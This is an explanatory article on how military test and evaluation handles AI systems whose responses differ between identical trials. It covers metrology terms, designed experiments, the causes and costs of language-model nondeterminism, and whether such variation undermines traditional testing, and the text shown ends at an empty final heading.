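# Testing military AI systems whose responses vary between identical trials

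## How military testing works and what it assumes about a repeated trial

Military test and evaluation checks whether a weapon, a sensor or a piece of software does what its users need before forces depend on it. The results inform decisions such as whether to buy a system in quantity or give it to a unit that may have to fight with it. The Defense Acquisition University's *Test & Evaluation Management Guide* (2016), a textbook for the people who run US weapons programs, describes the goal as giving decision-makers "timely and accurate information". In the United States, the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, is responsible for this work.

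In military test and evaluation, testers put a system in some situation, operate it and record what happens, and evaluators judge what the measurements mean. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study of the US Air Force by the country's main scientific advisory body, makes the same distinction. It says that testing collects data, and evaluation compares expected with actual performance to support a decision. For example, a test might show that a missile landed three metres from its target. Evaluators must then decide whether that is close enough, given the warhead, the target and what the buyer asked for. The US Army gives the two jobs to separate bodies. When the Defense Acquisition University's guide came out, one Army command ran most operational tests and a separate evaluation centre wrote the independent report that decision makers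 read.

A requirement is the buyer's statement of what the system must do and under what circumstances. The most important requirements are called "key performance parameters", which the Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) defines as capabilities a system must meet to support the evaluation of its worth in combat. The manual also requires each program to align its measures and pass criteria with the decisions they will inform.

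A trial is one execution of a test under stated conditions, ending in a recorded response. A condition is one combination of the factors the test varies, for instance a moving target at two kilometres in rain. A repeat run is another trial with every controlled factor held the same. Testers can fix the range and the target speed but not the wind, so the wind may differ between repeat runs.

### Developmental and operational testing

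US military testing comes in two kinds. To see the difference, suppose an army orders a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile with a camera in its nose, and requires it to hit a moving armoured vehicle at two kilometres in at least nine shots out of ten.

Developmental testing comes first. Engineers check the camera on a bench and leave the battery in a cold chamber overnight to see whether it still delivers its rated power. Then they fire missiles from a fixed stand at a target that rolls along a rail at a known speed. They compare each measurement with the specification. When something falls short, they change the design and test again.

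In operational testing, ordinary infantry with only the standard training course fire missiles taken from the production line. The crews of the "enemy" vehicles hide behind buildings and use smoke, and some of the shooting happens at night. The missile could pass every developmental test and still fail here. For example, a tired soldier might need twelve seconds to lock the camera onto a vehicle that is in the open for only eight.

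The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, relates developmental and operational testing to two terms from systems engineering. Developmental testing corresponds to verification, which checks whether the system meets its stated requirements, and operational testing to validation, which checks whether it performs as intended. US law describes operational testing as a field test under realistic conditions to determine whether an item is effective and suitable "for use in combat by typical military users". The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the instruction now in force, also requires that the item be representative of what the forces will field, that its operators be trained, and that the conditions include relevant environmental extremes and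 the threats expected over the program's life. In these documents, "suitable" covers whether the item breaks down and whether a unit can repair it and keep it supplied.

According to the National Academies committee, aircraft have traditionally gone through developmental and operational testing as separate phases. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers. If it passes, it moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to the developmental phase. The committee thought this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons over some 70 years, but not for software and AI. Current policy already makes this separation less strict. Under the 2024 instruction, operational testers are to use qualifying data from developmental events, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has recommended that both groups of testers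 have a say in a program's acquisition strategy.

US law also gives the people who judge a missile some independence from the program acquiring it. Since 1983, a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported to the Secretary of Defense. Before a major program goes into full production, the director must tell Congress whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the item is fit for combat.

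That office is now much smaller. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 in May 2025, though the number was back up to 45 by that September, and the list of programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in one fiscal year. Completed tests, cancellations and mergers explain some of the drop in programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. GAO described this as a risk and did not cite a known case of a faulty system reaching troops. Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that by the end of August 2026 the office had also removed its public reports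 from its website, which leaves outsiders with less to check its judgements against.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Anyone judging a test has to know how closely one result would agree with the next. Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard names for two kinds of agreement.

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same operators follow the same procedure with the same measuring system, in the same place and under the same operating conditions, on the same or similar objects within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the place, the operators or the measuring systems differ. (Usage elsewhere is looser. Programmers often say "reproducible" when they mean that the same code on the same machine gives the same answer again, which in metrology is nearer to repeatability.)

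Suppose one crew fires ten of the invented missiles from one launcher in one afternoon, and all ten land within a metre of each other. A crew from another regiment then fires ten more from another launcher on another range. These also land close together, but four metres to the left of the first group. Each crew's results are repeatable, but they didn't reproduce when the crew, launcher and site changed. At least one of these affects where the missiles land, and more firings by the original crew would never have revealed it. Operational testing, which deliberately changes the operators and the surroundings, partly checks whether developmental results reproduce.

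Metrologists defined these terms for measurements, where the usual worry is the instrument. In a weapon test the system itself also varies, so testers need to know how precise their instruments are before they attribute variation in the results to the weapon. If a tracking radar locates a missile's impacts to within ten centimetres and the impacts lie two metres apart, nearly all of the spread comes from the missile and its surroundings. If the radar is only precise to two metres, testers can't learn much from the test about the missile's consistency.

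### Designed experiments

Many factors affect a missile's performance, and firing missiles under every combination of them costs too much. A designed experiment is a test plan that varies several factors systematically so that testers can separate their effects. The 2024 Department of Defense instruction lists design of experiments among the methods the department expects testers to use.

A missile test might vary three factors with two settings each: short or long range, clear air or dust, and a still or moving target. Testers fire one missile in each of the eight possible conditions. To measure the effect of range, they compare the average miss distance of the four long shots with that of the four short ones. Dust and movement cancel out because both groups contain the same mix of them. The same eight firings can also be used to measure the effects of dust and movement. If the testers fired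 all the long shots on a dusty day and all the short shots on a clear one, no analysis could separate the effect of range from that of dust. For the same reason, testers shuffle the order of the firings so that a wind that rises through the afternoon doesn't affect only one setting.

The other thing a designed experiment can catch is an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose the average miss (figures invented) comes out like this:

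| | Clear air | Dust |
|---|---|---|
| Still target | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |
| Moving target | 1.3 m | 3.5 m |

A tester who changed one factor at a time, starting from a still target in clear air, would find that dust adds 0.2 metres and movement adds 0.3. Adding both effects to the baseline gives a prediction of 1.5 metres for a moving target in dust. The real figure is 3.5 metres, but the tester would not discover this because one-at-a-time testing includes no shots at a moving target in dust.

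Each of these comparisons assumes that results differ noticeably more between conditions than between repeat runs in the same condition. With one missile per condition, the testers have little direct evidence of whether this is true.

### Two traditions of reading a result

How much a single trial proves is a question on which two engineering cultures grew up with different habits.

A programmer who writes a routine to convert map coordinates checks it by entering a known point and comparing the output with the right answer. If they match, that case is settled. Nobody repeats the identical check forty times, because conventional code is mostly deterministic, meaning it gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are the same. Programmers put their effort into finding different cases to try. Teams do rerun old checks after every change to the program, but they do this to find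 anything the change broke, not to gather a sample. When a check passes once and then fails with no change to the code, programmers call it "flaky" and look for the fault.

Shells fired from the same barrel at the same elevation scatter because the propellant burns a little differently each time and the wind shifts, so weapon testers report accuracy over many shots. A common figure is the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aim point that contains half of the impacts. Reliability engineers similarly report the average number of operating hours between failures. Testers can learn very little from a single hit, because a missile that hits 95% of the time and one that hits 50% of the time will both often hit on the first attempt.

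These habits were never fully separate. The Department of Defense's manual on test plans calls for measures of reliability "for both hardware and software", so official policy already includes rates for at least some of what programs do. But the habits persist, and each depends on assumptions about the test article, the particular item or version under test.

Software checks and missile firings both need a fixed configuration. A software check applies to one version of the code, and changing one line can in principle undo it. Firing a missile destroys it, so a repeat trial has to use another, and testers assume that two missiles from the same production line are similar enough. To guard against drift, the 2024 instruction requires testers to review data they have already accepted, in case later changes to hardware or software have affected it.

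Both also need a known envelope of use, the range of circumstances in which the system is meant to work. For the coordinate routine, this is a list of permitted inputs. For the missile, it covers temperatures, distances, target speeds and enemy countermeasures, and is less certain because it depends partly on what the enemy does. The Defense Science Board noted that years can pass between setting a program's requirements and its final operational test, and that the threat often changes in the meantime.

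The last assumption is that results at the tested points indicate what happens between them. Weapon testers generally expect performance to change smoothly. If a missile misses by 1.0 metre on average at one kilometre and by 1.4 at two, they expect something like 1.2 at a kilometre and a half, because drag and fuel consumption change gradually. This lets them use a few dozen firings to represent the missile's whole operating envelope. Software testers can't expect smoothness, since a program can work for every number up to 999 and crash at 1,000. Instead, they sort the inputs into groups that the code should handle by the same steps, try one or two from each group, and pay special attention to the edges. This works because a person wrote the steps and another person can read them.

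### Machine-learning components

A machine-learning component is software that gets its behaviour largely from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In training, a computer adjusts a large set of internal numbers until the component's outputs fit a collection of examples. In use, which engineers call inference, the component applies those numbers to new inputs. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023) notes that standard image-recognition models train on millions of pictures, and that measurements taken against the training collection are informative about operations only if the collection represents the conditions of use.

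The numbers learned in training usually stay fixed afterward, so a tester can treat the result as one version of the system. Retraining the component on new data creates a new version that someone has to evaluate. Some systems keep learning while in service, which the committee called "particularly vexing for testing" because the system changes while it is being tested.

Suppose the makers of the invented missile replace the hand-written program behind its camera with a component trained on photographs of vehicles. Because the new part is software, a programmer would probably show it a picture of a tank and pass the test case if the label is right. A weapon tester would want to know how often it finds real tanks through smoke and bad light. The component has no hand-written recognition steps to read, so testers can't use them to sort inputs into groups in the usual way. Nor can they rely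 on the laws of physics to ensure that its answers change smoothly from one picture to the next. The Department of Defense has issued separate guidance for such systems. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing.

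## Why the same trial can give different responses

Suppose an army headquarters is testing a program that reads patrol reports and writes a short summary for the commander. Testers run the same version of the program twice on the same twelve reports. The first summary names the northern of two bridges as the enemy column's likely crossing point, and the second lists both as possible.

Five things could explain why the same trial gives different responses. The program may choose its words partly at random. The computer's arithmetic may have differed slightly between trials. The input may have differed slightly, or messages inside the system may have arrived in a different order. Finally, the system may have changed between trials, because it learned from the first one or because someone updated it. Such a change can look like run-to-run variation from the outside, but it is a separate problem,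 because that term strictly means differences between repeat runs of one fixed version.

Testers need to know which source is causing the variation because the remedies differ. They can turn off random word choice with a setting, but they can't make the sunlight identical on two drone flights.

A component is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. It is stochastic if its output depends partly on chance, even with the same input and starting state. It is input-sensitive if changes in input too small for testers to control can produce large changes in output. A deterministic component can also be input-sensitive, which causes a good deal of confusion.

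### Random choice of words

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and a separate routine uses a random number to pick one, a process called sampling. If "northern" has a probability of 60%, about six runs in ten will continue with "northern". A setting called the temperature controls how much the choice depends on chance. Raising it makes the routine pick unlikely tokens more often, and at zero the routine always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

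Sampling makes the program stochastic for its users, but the computer calculates the random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed normally gives the same sequence. An engineer who fixes the seed can therefore often get the same text again, but not always. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that changing the order of computation can alter the sequence of random numbers even when the seed stays the same.

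Some users want the variation. For example, a planning staff that asks for five different ways to take a hill would have little use for a program that writes the same plan each time.

### Rounding, server load and flipped words

Commercial language models can give different answers to the same question even when their temperature is set to zero. This setting is meant to produce greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the US AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains in detail why the answers still vary.

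The same trial can give different responses partly because of how computers store numbers. Most calculations in a language model use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

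Real machines round constantly, though less visibly. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times, added them up each time and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. Language models often run in a 16-bit format, BF16, which is so coarse that it stores 1.00012 as 1.0. The 32-bit format FP32 rounds much more finely but takes twice the memory.

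Most of these models run on a graphics processor, or GPU, a chip with many cores working in parallel. Some GPU routines add the cores' results in whatever order they finish, so the total can vary between runs. Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model almost never uses such routines in normal operation, contrary to a popular theory of why the order of addition changes. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

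A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch varies, and GPU software divides up the work differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, to be added by a chip with two cores. If the row is alone in the batch, the chip gives half of it to each core and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four rows, there are enough to keep both cores busy, so each core adds whole rows and computes ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. Rounding can make the two totals differ.

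A request's arithmetic therefore depends on how many other requests the server is handling. The server's engineers can correctly call it deterministic, because exactly the same set of requests would produce exactly the same outputs. But a single user cannot see or control the other requests, so the same request can give that user different outputs. At the headquarters, an officer might run the summary program alone at three in the morning and again at eight, when forty colleagues have logged on. To repeat the first trial exactly, testers would have to recreate the whole building's workload.

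The rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another configuration, with the same question and text so far, the probabilities were 46.65% for "have" and 46.64% for "know". Greedy decoding picks the more probable token however small the margin, so the two runs produced different words.

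The difference then grows, because the model uses each token it has written as input for the next. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this by sending 350 requests to a small language model one at a time, then sending them again as ordinary traffic at six per second. The two answers to a request usually agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, though, most pairs agreed for close to zero tokens before differing again.

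### How much the answers varied

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab gave the large open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The experiment did not measure whether the later differences affected accuracy.

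Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy of four language models on mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. They ran each model on twelve set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Across these set-ups, the standard deviation of one model's score on a set of 30 competition problems was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32.

The 9-point figure, now the study's best-known result, comes from a set of only 30 problems. Each answer moves the score by 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9 is roughly three answers. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's score had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The wording of the answers varied far more than the scores. On those 500 problems, more than 90% of the answers differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, against 2.2% in FP32. Reasoning models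 were the worst affected, because they write out long workings before they answer and so encounter many more near-ties.

Moving a model to another type of GPU also changes the equipment, so part of this spread is what metrologists call poor reproducibility, not run-to-run variation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, running three models on four problem sets with three types of GPU. Between 31% and 100% of the problems gave different text on at least one pair of GPU types. When only the make-up of the batches changed on a single type, 6% to 25% of the paired answers differed in ten of the twelve combinations of model and problem set, and none differed in the other two.

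Cooper and colleagues also counted near-ties. In about one position in a hundred, the leading token was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up, and in about one in ten thousand the gap was around 0.1%. Making the arithmetic ten times more precise therefore removes about nine in ten flips, but no level of precision short of exact agreement removes them all.

The same researchers found a source of variation that any tester could miss. The template for one of their models silently inserted the current date into every prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the prompts changed, and up to 37.6% of them gave different text on different GPUs when they would otherwise have matched. This looked like a hardware effect until the researchers held the date constant.

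All of these experiments used language models on data-centre hardware. The camera software in a missile has no other users, and if it always processes one picture at a time on one type of chip, server load can't affect it. Rounding is likely to be a minor source of variation in that software, but it could be a major one in a headquarters program that runs on a shared server.

### A deterministic classifier that gives different answers

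Some systems make no random choices and use no shared server. For example, a drone might carry an image classifier, a program that decides what kind of object a picture shows. The classifier is frozen, meaning that the numbers it learned in training no longer change. If engineers in a laboratory give it the same stored picture of a truck a thousand times, they get exactly the same score each time.

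Testers then park that truck in a field and fly the drone over it twice, at the same height and speed, along the same route. The classifier detects a truck on the first pass and nothing on the second.

The classifier is still deterministic. On the second pass the drone was half a metre further left, the sun had moved a little, and the camera's sensor had added its own electrical noise, as it does to every picture. Almost every pixel was slightly different, so the classifier received a different input, and a deterministic classifier can respond differently to different inputs. But the drone did show run-to-run variation, because the testers got two responses while keeping every condition they could control the same. Since sensor noise is random, one could fairly call the drone as a whole stochastic even though its classifier is not.

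Such a small change can matter so much partly because the classifier turns a score into a yes or no. If it reports a truck at any score above 0.50, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to opposite reports. A human observer with a borderline view of a truck might waver in much the same way. It is more troubling when the score itself jumps, say from 0.90 to 0.20, between two pictures that a person would struggle to tell apart. This can happen because a picture contains perhaps a million pixels, and many tiny changes can add up if they all push the score in the same direction.

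The Department of Defense calls this tendency brittleness in its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI. It describes the result as "practical irreproducibility", meaning that testers may be unable to recreate a trial's conditions exactly at the level of the model's input. The problem is practical because two identical pictures could in principle produce the same output, but testers have no way to capture the same picture twice.

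Ordinary weapons have sudden changes in behaviour too, but engineers usually know where to expect them. Test teams know from physics, for instance, that an aircraft will handle differently as it approaches the speed of sound. According to the guidebook, no theory predicts where problems will occur in most machine-learning components, and they can be scattered through the middle of the operating envelope instead of along its edges. Another of the department's publications, the undated web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes "chaotic changes in response to small input variations". The later section on dividing trials between repetition and coverage discusses how this affects designed experiments.

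To find out whether input sensitivity explains a particular difference, engineers can save the pictures the drone's camera took and feed them back to the classifier after the flight. If each set of pictures gives the same result as it did in flight, the difference came from the pictures. If a result changes, they should look for a cause inside the software. This test requires access to the classifier on its own, which the Department of Defense acknowledges the government doesn't have in some programs.

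### Timing, software agents and people

Many military systems consist of several programs that exchange messages. Each program may be deterministic, but when a message arrives depends on the network, how busy each computer is and when the sensors took their measurements.

Suppose an air-defence post combines a radar with a camera. In the first trial, the radar reports an aircraft, and the software matches the camera's report to it a moment later. In a repeat trial, the reports have the same contents, but the camera's arrives 40 milliseconds earlier, before the radar's. With no radar report to match it to, the software opens a record for a new aircraft, then opens a second when the radar's report arrives. The operator sees two aircraft and may fire two interceptors.

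Groups of software agents, programs that choose their own next steps, can magnify such differences. If six drones divide a search area by letting the first one to claim a sector keep it, one lost radio message can give a sector to a different drone, which then approaches from another side and finds a vehicle earlier or later. A single agent that makes a series of decisions can also magnify differences. The Department of Defense notes that developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns a strategy from the results of whole attempts, for automated defensive weapons and electronic warfare. When a jammer switches frequency, the enemy radar responds, and the jammer's next decision starts from a new situation, so an early difference can spread through the rest of the trial.

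People add variation too. An operator may take three seconds to approve a target in one run and five in the next, by which time the target has gone behind a building. A crew that has just run a scenario also remembers where the enemy will appear, so its second trial isn't a true repeat.

Some effects only appear when people and machines work together. For example, two people talking over a delayed voice link tend to start speaking at the same moment, both stop, and then start again together. The Department of Defense uses this to illustrate emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole system that is hard to predict from its parts. Testing the radio and the people separately would not reveal it. In its guidebook, the department therefore asks test teams whether their simulations include the randomness in sensor inputs, in the response of moving parts and in the timing of computations.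 A simulation that delivers every message on schedule will make a system look more consistent than it is.

### Systems that change between trials

An electronic-warfare receiver that keeps learning in service might add unfamiliar radar signals to its library as it picks them up. In the first trial it labels a new signal "unknown". In the second it recognises the signal, which is now in its library. Even a deterministic receiver can respond differently in this way, because its internal state was different when the second trial began.

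A system can respond differently to the same trial even if it doesn't retrain itself. A language-model assistant that keeps notes from earlier conversations will start a second trial with notes from the first. If the model runs on a contractor's server, the contractor may replace it between trials without the testers noticing. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) warn that AI-enabled systems can change between development and fielding, so that problems emerge late, when they are expensive to fix.

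The Department of Defense goes further on its web page, describing fixed configurations for testing as "a thing of the past". That seems too strong, since many developers freeze a classifier before delivery. If a system does learn or keep a memory, testers can often save its state before the first trial and restore it before each repeat. They also need to record the exact version of every component, including those on someone else's server. If they skip these steps, they may mistake a changed system for an inconsistent one. A later section covers how much to retest after a deliberate change.

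### Two models from the same training

Differences also arise before a system's first trial. Training normally starts with random values for the model's internal numbers, and the training software shows the model its examples in small groups, in a random order. Seif and colleagues list these among the reasons machine-learning results are hard to reproduce, along with differences between versions of the software libraries. A developer who runs the same training procedure twice on the same data gets two different models, a difference called training-run variation.

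Suppose the makers of the invented anti-tank missile train its camera software twice on the same photographs. Both models recognise 94% of the vehicles in a set of test pictures, but one tends to miss vehicles under camouflage nets and the other tends to miss vehicles seen from behind. Once frozen, each model always gives the same output for the same picture.

Detecting differences between models trained on the same data with the same procedure requires training several models and comparing them, because repeat runs of one model can't reveal those differences. If the army installs copies of one model in every missile, it mostly needs to know how good that model is. The differences matter more when the developer trains a replacement, which may have different weaknesses even if the data and procedure haven't changed. The old model's test results therefore don't automatically apply to the new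 one.

Developers can also fix the random seed in training, which helps them rebuild the same model later. Fixing the seed doesn't show whether that model is typical of what the training procedure produces.

### What it costs to remove the variation

Engineers can remove some of this variation, most easily the random choice of words. Fixing the seed or using greedy decoding adds almost no computing time, though greedy decoding also removes any useful variety.

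Removing the effect of server load takes more work. The usual method is batch-invariant computation, which forces the GPU to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Using this method, Thinking Machines Lab repeated its Feynman test and got 1,000 identical answers. Popular open-source programs for running language models, including SGLang and vLLM, soon adopted the idea. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes SGLang's version.

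These methods run more slowly because the GPU can no longer choose the fastest way to divide up each job. The measurements below come from different models and hardware, so they show the range of slowdowns but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Measurement | Ordinary mode | Batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: time to answer 1,000 short requests | 26 seconds | 42 seconds |
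| Gond and colleagues: output with 11 requests running at once | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues: time to produce one more token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds |

In the test by Gond and colleagues, only one of the eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, but all eleven slowed down. In a headquarters, one officer's audit could similarly delay everyone else's work.

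Newer methods reduce the slowdown. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast routines but process each new prompt by itself, then add dummy entries while the model writes to keep the batch size constant. They also attach the random numbers to each request, so its position in the batch doesn't change which ones it gets. In their tests, this cut the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. Gond and colleagues let the model write at full speed, recompute its recent tokens under fixed conditions, and throw away any that don't match. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

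Another approach is to use more precise arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues found that running everything in 32-bit precision (FP32) nearly eliminated the differences but doubled memory use and running time. Their compromise stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and differences appeared in fewer than 3.4% of problems. Cooper and colleagues built on this by fixing the order of additions across three types of GPU for the largest part of the calculation. In the only test that still showed a difference, one token out of 381,426 changed.

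A "deterministic" setting doesn't always make a model's calculations repeat exactly. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, checked whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang produced exactly the same scores for every possible next token under different working conditions. This is a stricter test than comparing the texts, because scores can differ without changing a word. With one of Meta's Llama models, vLLM's mode matched in all 296 comparisons of different batches. With one of Google's Gemma models, it matched in only 193 or 242 of the 296, depending on which routine handled part of the calculation. Qin and colleagues then built a system with a mathematical proof that its scores don't depend on the other requests, and it passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

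Even that proof covers only one fixed configuration. Zhao and colleagues' method likewise doesn't guarantee the same answers if the hardware, the number format or the version of the GPU routines changes. This matters for military use because a contractor may test a model on a data-centre GPU and the army may run it on a smaller chip in a vehicle, where its answers may differ even if they were repeatable in testing.

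None of these methods reduces the variation that comes from the drone and the truck. Testers can replay saved pictures or run the whole trial in a simulation, where they control every pixel and every message. Outdoors, each pass will be a little different. Developers can try to make a classifier less sensitive to small changes, and designers can make a program wait for all its reports before it acts, though this slows its response. Both changes may reduce the variation in responses, but the weather and people's behavior will still vary between trials.

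A repeatable response can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues state that their definition of determinism does not cover correctness, so a system can satisfy it while producing the wrong output. If a frozen classifier mistakes a particular picture of an ambulance for an armoured vehicle, it will make the same mistake every time, and testers will learn nothing new by running the picture again.

Fixing the seed can also hide a program's unreliability. Suppose the headquarters program names the right bridge in 70% of runs on a given set of reports. Once engineers fix the seed, it gives the same summary every time, whether right or wrong. If the summary is right, testers see a perfect record on those reports, even though the program is no better at judging where the column will cross and may name the wrong bridge if someone rewords one sentence of a patrol report. For this reason among others,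 Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers who have the computing resources keep the sampling on, run each problem several times and report the average with its margin of error. They suggest a single greedy run in FP32 for those who don't.

Repeatability is still useful for finding out why something went wrong. Engineers who can reproduce a bad summary exactly can change one thing at a time until it goes away, and investigators can replay what a system produced on the day of an accident. Gond and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that deterministic language models were still used mainly for debugging and verification, perhaps because they are expensive to run.

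## Does varying response break traditional testing?

Young (2024) says in *Testing Military Systems enabled by Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that the principles of test and evaluation don't depend on the technology under test, but that AI brings new challenges because the system's response "may vary through successive trials". Young, a group captain in Australia's armed forces, was proposing a conference talk on how to adapt existing test methods, and he offered his ideas as a start to discussion.

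Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) took a similar view in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They argued that AI does not change the steps of testing but makes the standard techniques for carrying them out less effective. Testers of any system have to identify its tasks, choose measurable outcomes, work out which conditions affect those outcomes, and pick test points that support conclusions about untested conditions.

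Official guidance sounds gloomier. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense calls traditional comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because their outputs are unpredictable in practice. Slides about the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, add that nobody can comprehensively predict a system's outputs over many iterations. Pushed to its limit, this worry becomes an argument that testing can't work at all:

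1. Testing justifies an inference from the trials people observed to how a system will behave in the field.
2. That inference needs a stable test article.
3. Machine-learning components respond differently in identical trials.
4. So the inference fails for systems that contain them.

This is cruder than anything in the guidebook, but every line of it is partly true, and it's worth seeing where it goes wrong.

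### From the trial to the field

Tr results alone never justify a conclusion about how a system will perform later or in other conditions. An army can infer little about a missile's performance in the Arctic from ten hits in a desert unless it has an argument that cold won't affect the missile. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes this using an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument that connects them. Varying responses weaken the argument that a hit on Tuesday indicates how the system will perform next month, though they don't make the evidence of Tuesday's hit false.

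Knowledge of how a system works can also replace trials. Porter and colleagues compare two landmines. One explodes when enough weight presses on a plate, and the other combines readings from several kinds of sensor. Both make the same decision, but engineers understand the pressure plate well enough to predict its behaviour in conditions they never tested. They would have to test the sensor mine in many more conditions. This would be true even if the sensor mine responded identically in every repeat run, so some of the trouble that people blame on variation comes from not understanding the system.

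And one use of testing survives any amount of variation. A trial in which the system fails proves that it can fail.

### Shells, crews and stable odds

A stable test article could mean one that gives the same response every time, or one whose odds of each response stay the same. Artillery is stable only in the second sense. A gun's shells land in different places, but if half of them land within 50 metres of the aim point this week and half do next week, a commander can plan with that gun.

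Testers can treat some AI in the same way. Porter and colleagues identify systems that only choose the next action towards a goal someone else has set, such as an autopilot. Existing measures, including the probability of a hit, are usually good enough for these systems. The probability of success can stay the same even when individual outcomes differ, and testers can estimate it from repeated trials, as the next section explains.

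Human crews also vary between trials, and their variation is harder to handle than that of shells because crews get tired and learn. Operational tests include this variation on purpose, and few people consider them worthless because of it. A missile's score, for example, reflects any hesitation by the soldiers who fired it.

Porter and colleagues borrow a procedure from medicine for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. A trainee doctor learns every skill but at first performs only the safest ones, under supervision. Similarly, a force could field an AI system's least risky function and record what the system would have done with the riskier ones. The force would then widen the system's permissions as the record improved. For teams of people and machines, Porter and colleagues recommend starting from methods that behavioural scientists and sports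 statisticians already use.

Both comparisons have limits, though. Shells scatter around the aim point, and small misses are more common than large ones. A classifier's errors don't tend to be small in this way. It can label an ambulance as a tank, and it is hard to define a near miss in classification.

People also differ from one another, so if one gunner confuses two types of vehicle, the gunner in the next vehicle may not. If an army installs the same model in 500 vehicles, all 500 share its weaknesses. Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular jobs) can fail together for the same reason. Testers can't demonstrate this kind of shared failure by testing a single system.

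### Frozen models

Some machine-learning components respond the same way in identical trials. As the drone example in the previous section showed, a frozen image classifier gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same picture. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI mainly covers systems of roughly this kind. Under the manual, testers assess a trained model "when intended learning is complete". It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

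The same manual calls AI models "often complex and stochastic", but its advice to testers to take stochastic behaviour into account refers to variation between training runs. That variation doesn't mean that the one model in the delivered system will vary between repeat runs. Some products sold as AI contain no learned component, and the guidebook describes programs with human-written rules as "just software" from a tester's point of view.

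This objection is weaker than it seems, because armed forces don't field classifiers by themselves. They field them in systems such as drones, whose cameras never take the same picture twice. One could revise the argument to say that *systems* with machine-learning components vary between trials under the same controlled conditions. That is true, but it is also true of every gun and missile ever tested.

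Variation between identical trials therefore doesn't show that traditional testing fails. Predicting performance in the field from test results requires the odds of each response to be stable, and a machine-learning system's responses can vary even when those odds are stable. The argument against traditional testing would succeed if the odds changed between trials, or between the test and the field.

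### What does fail

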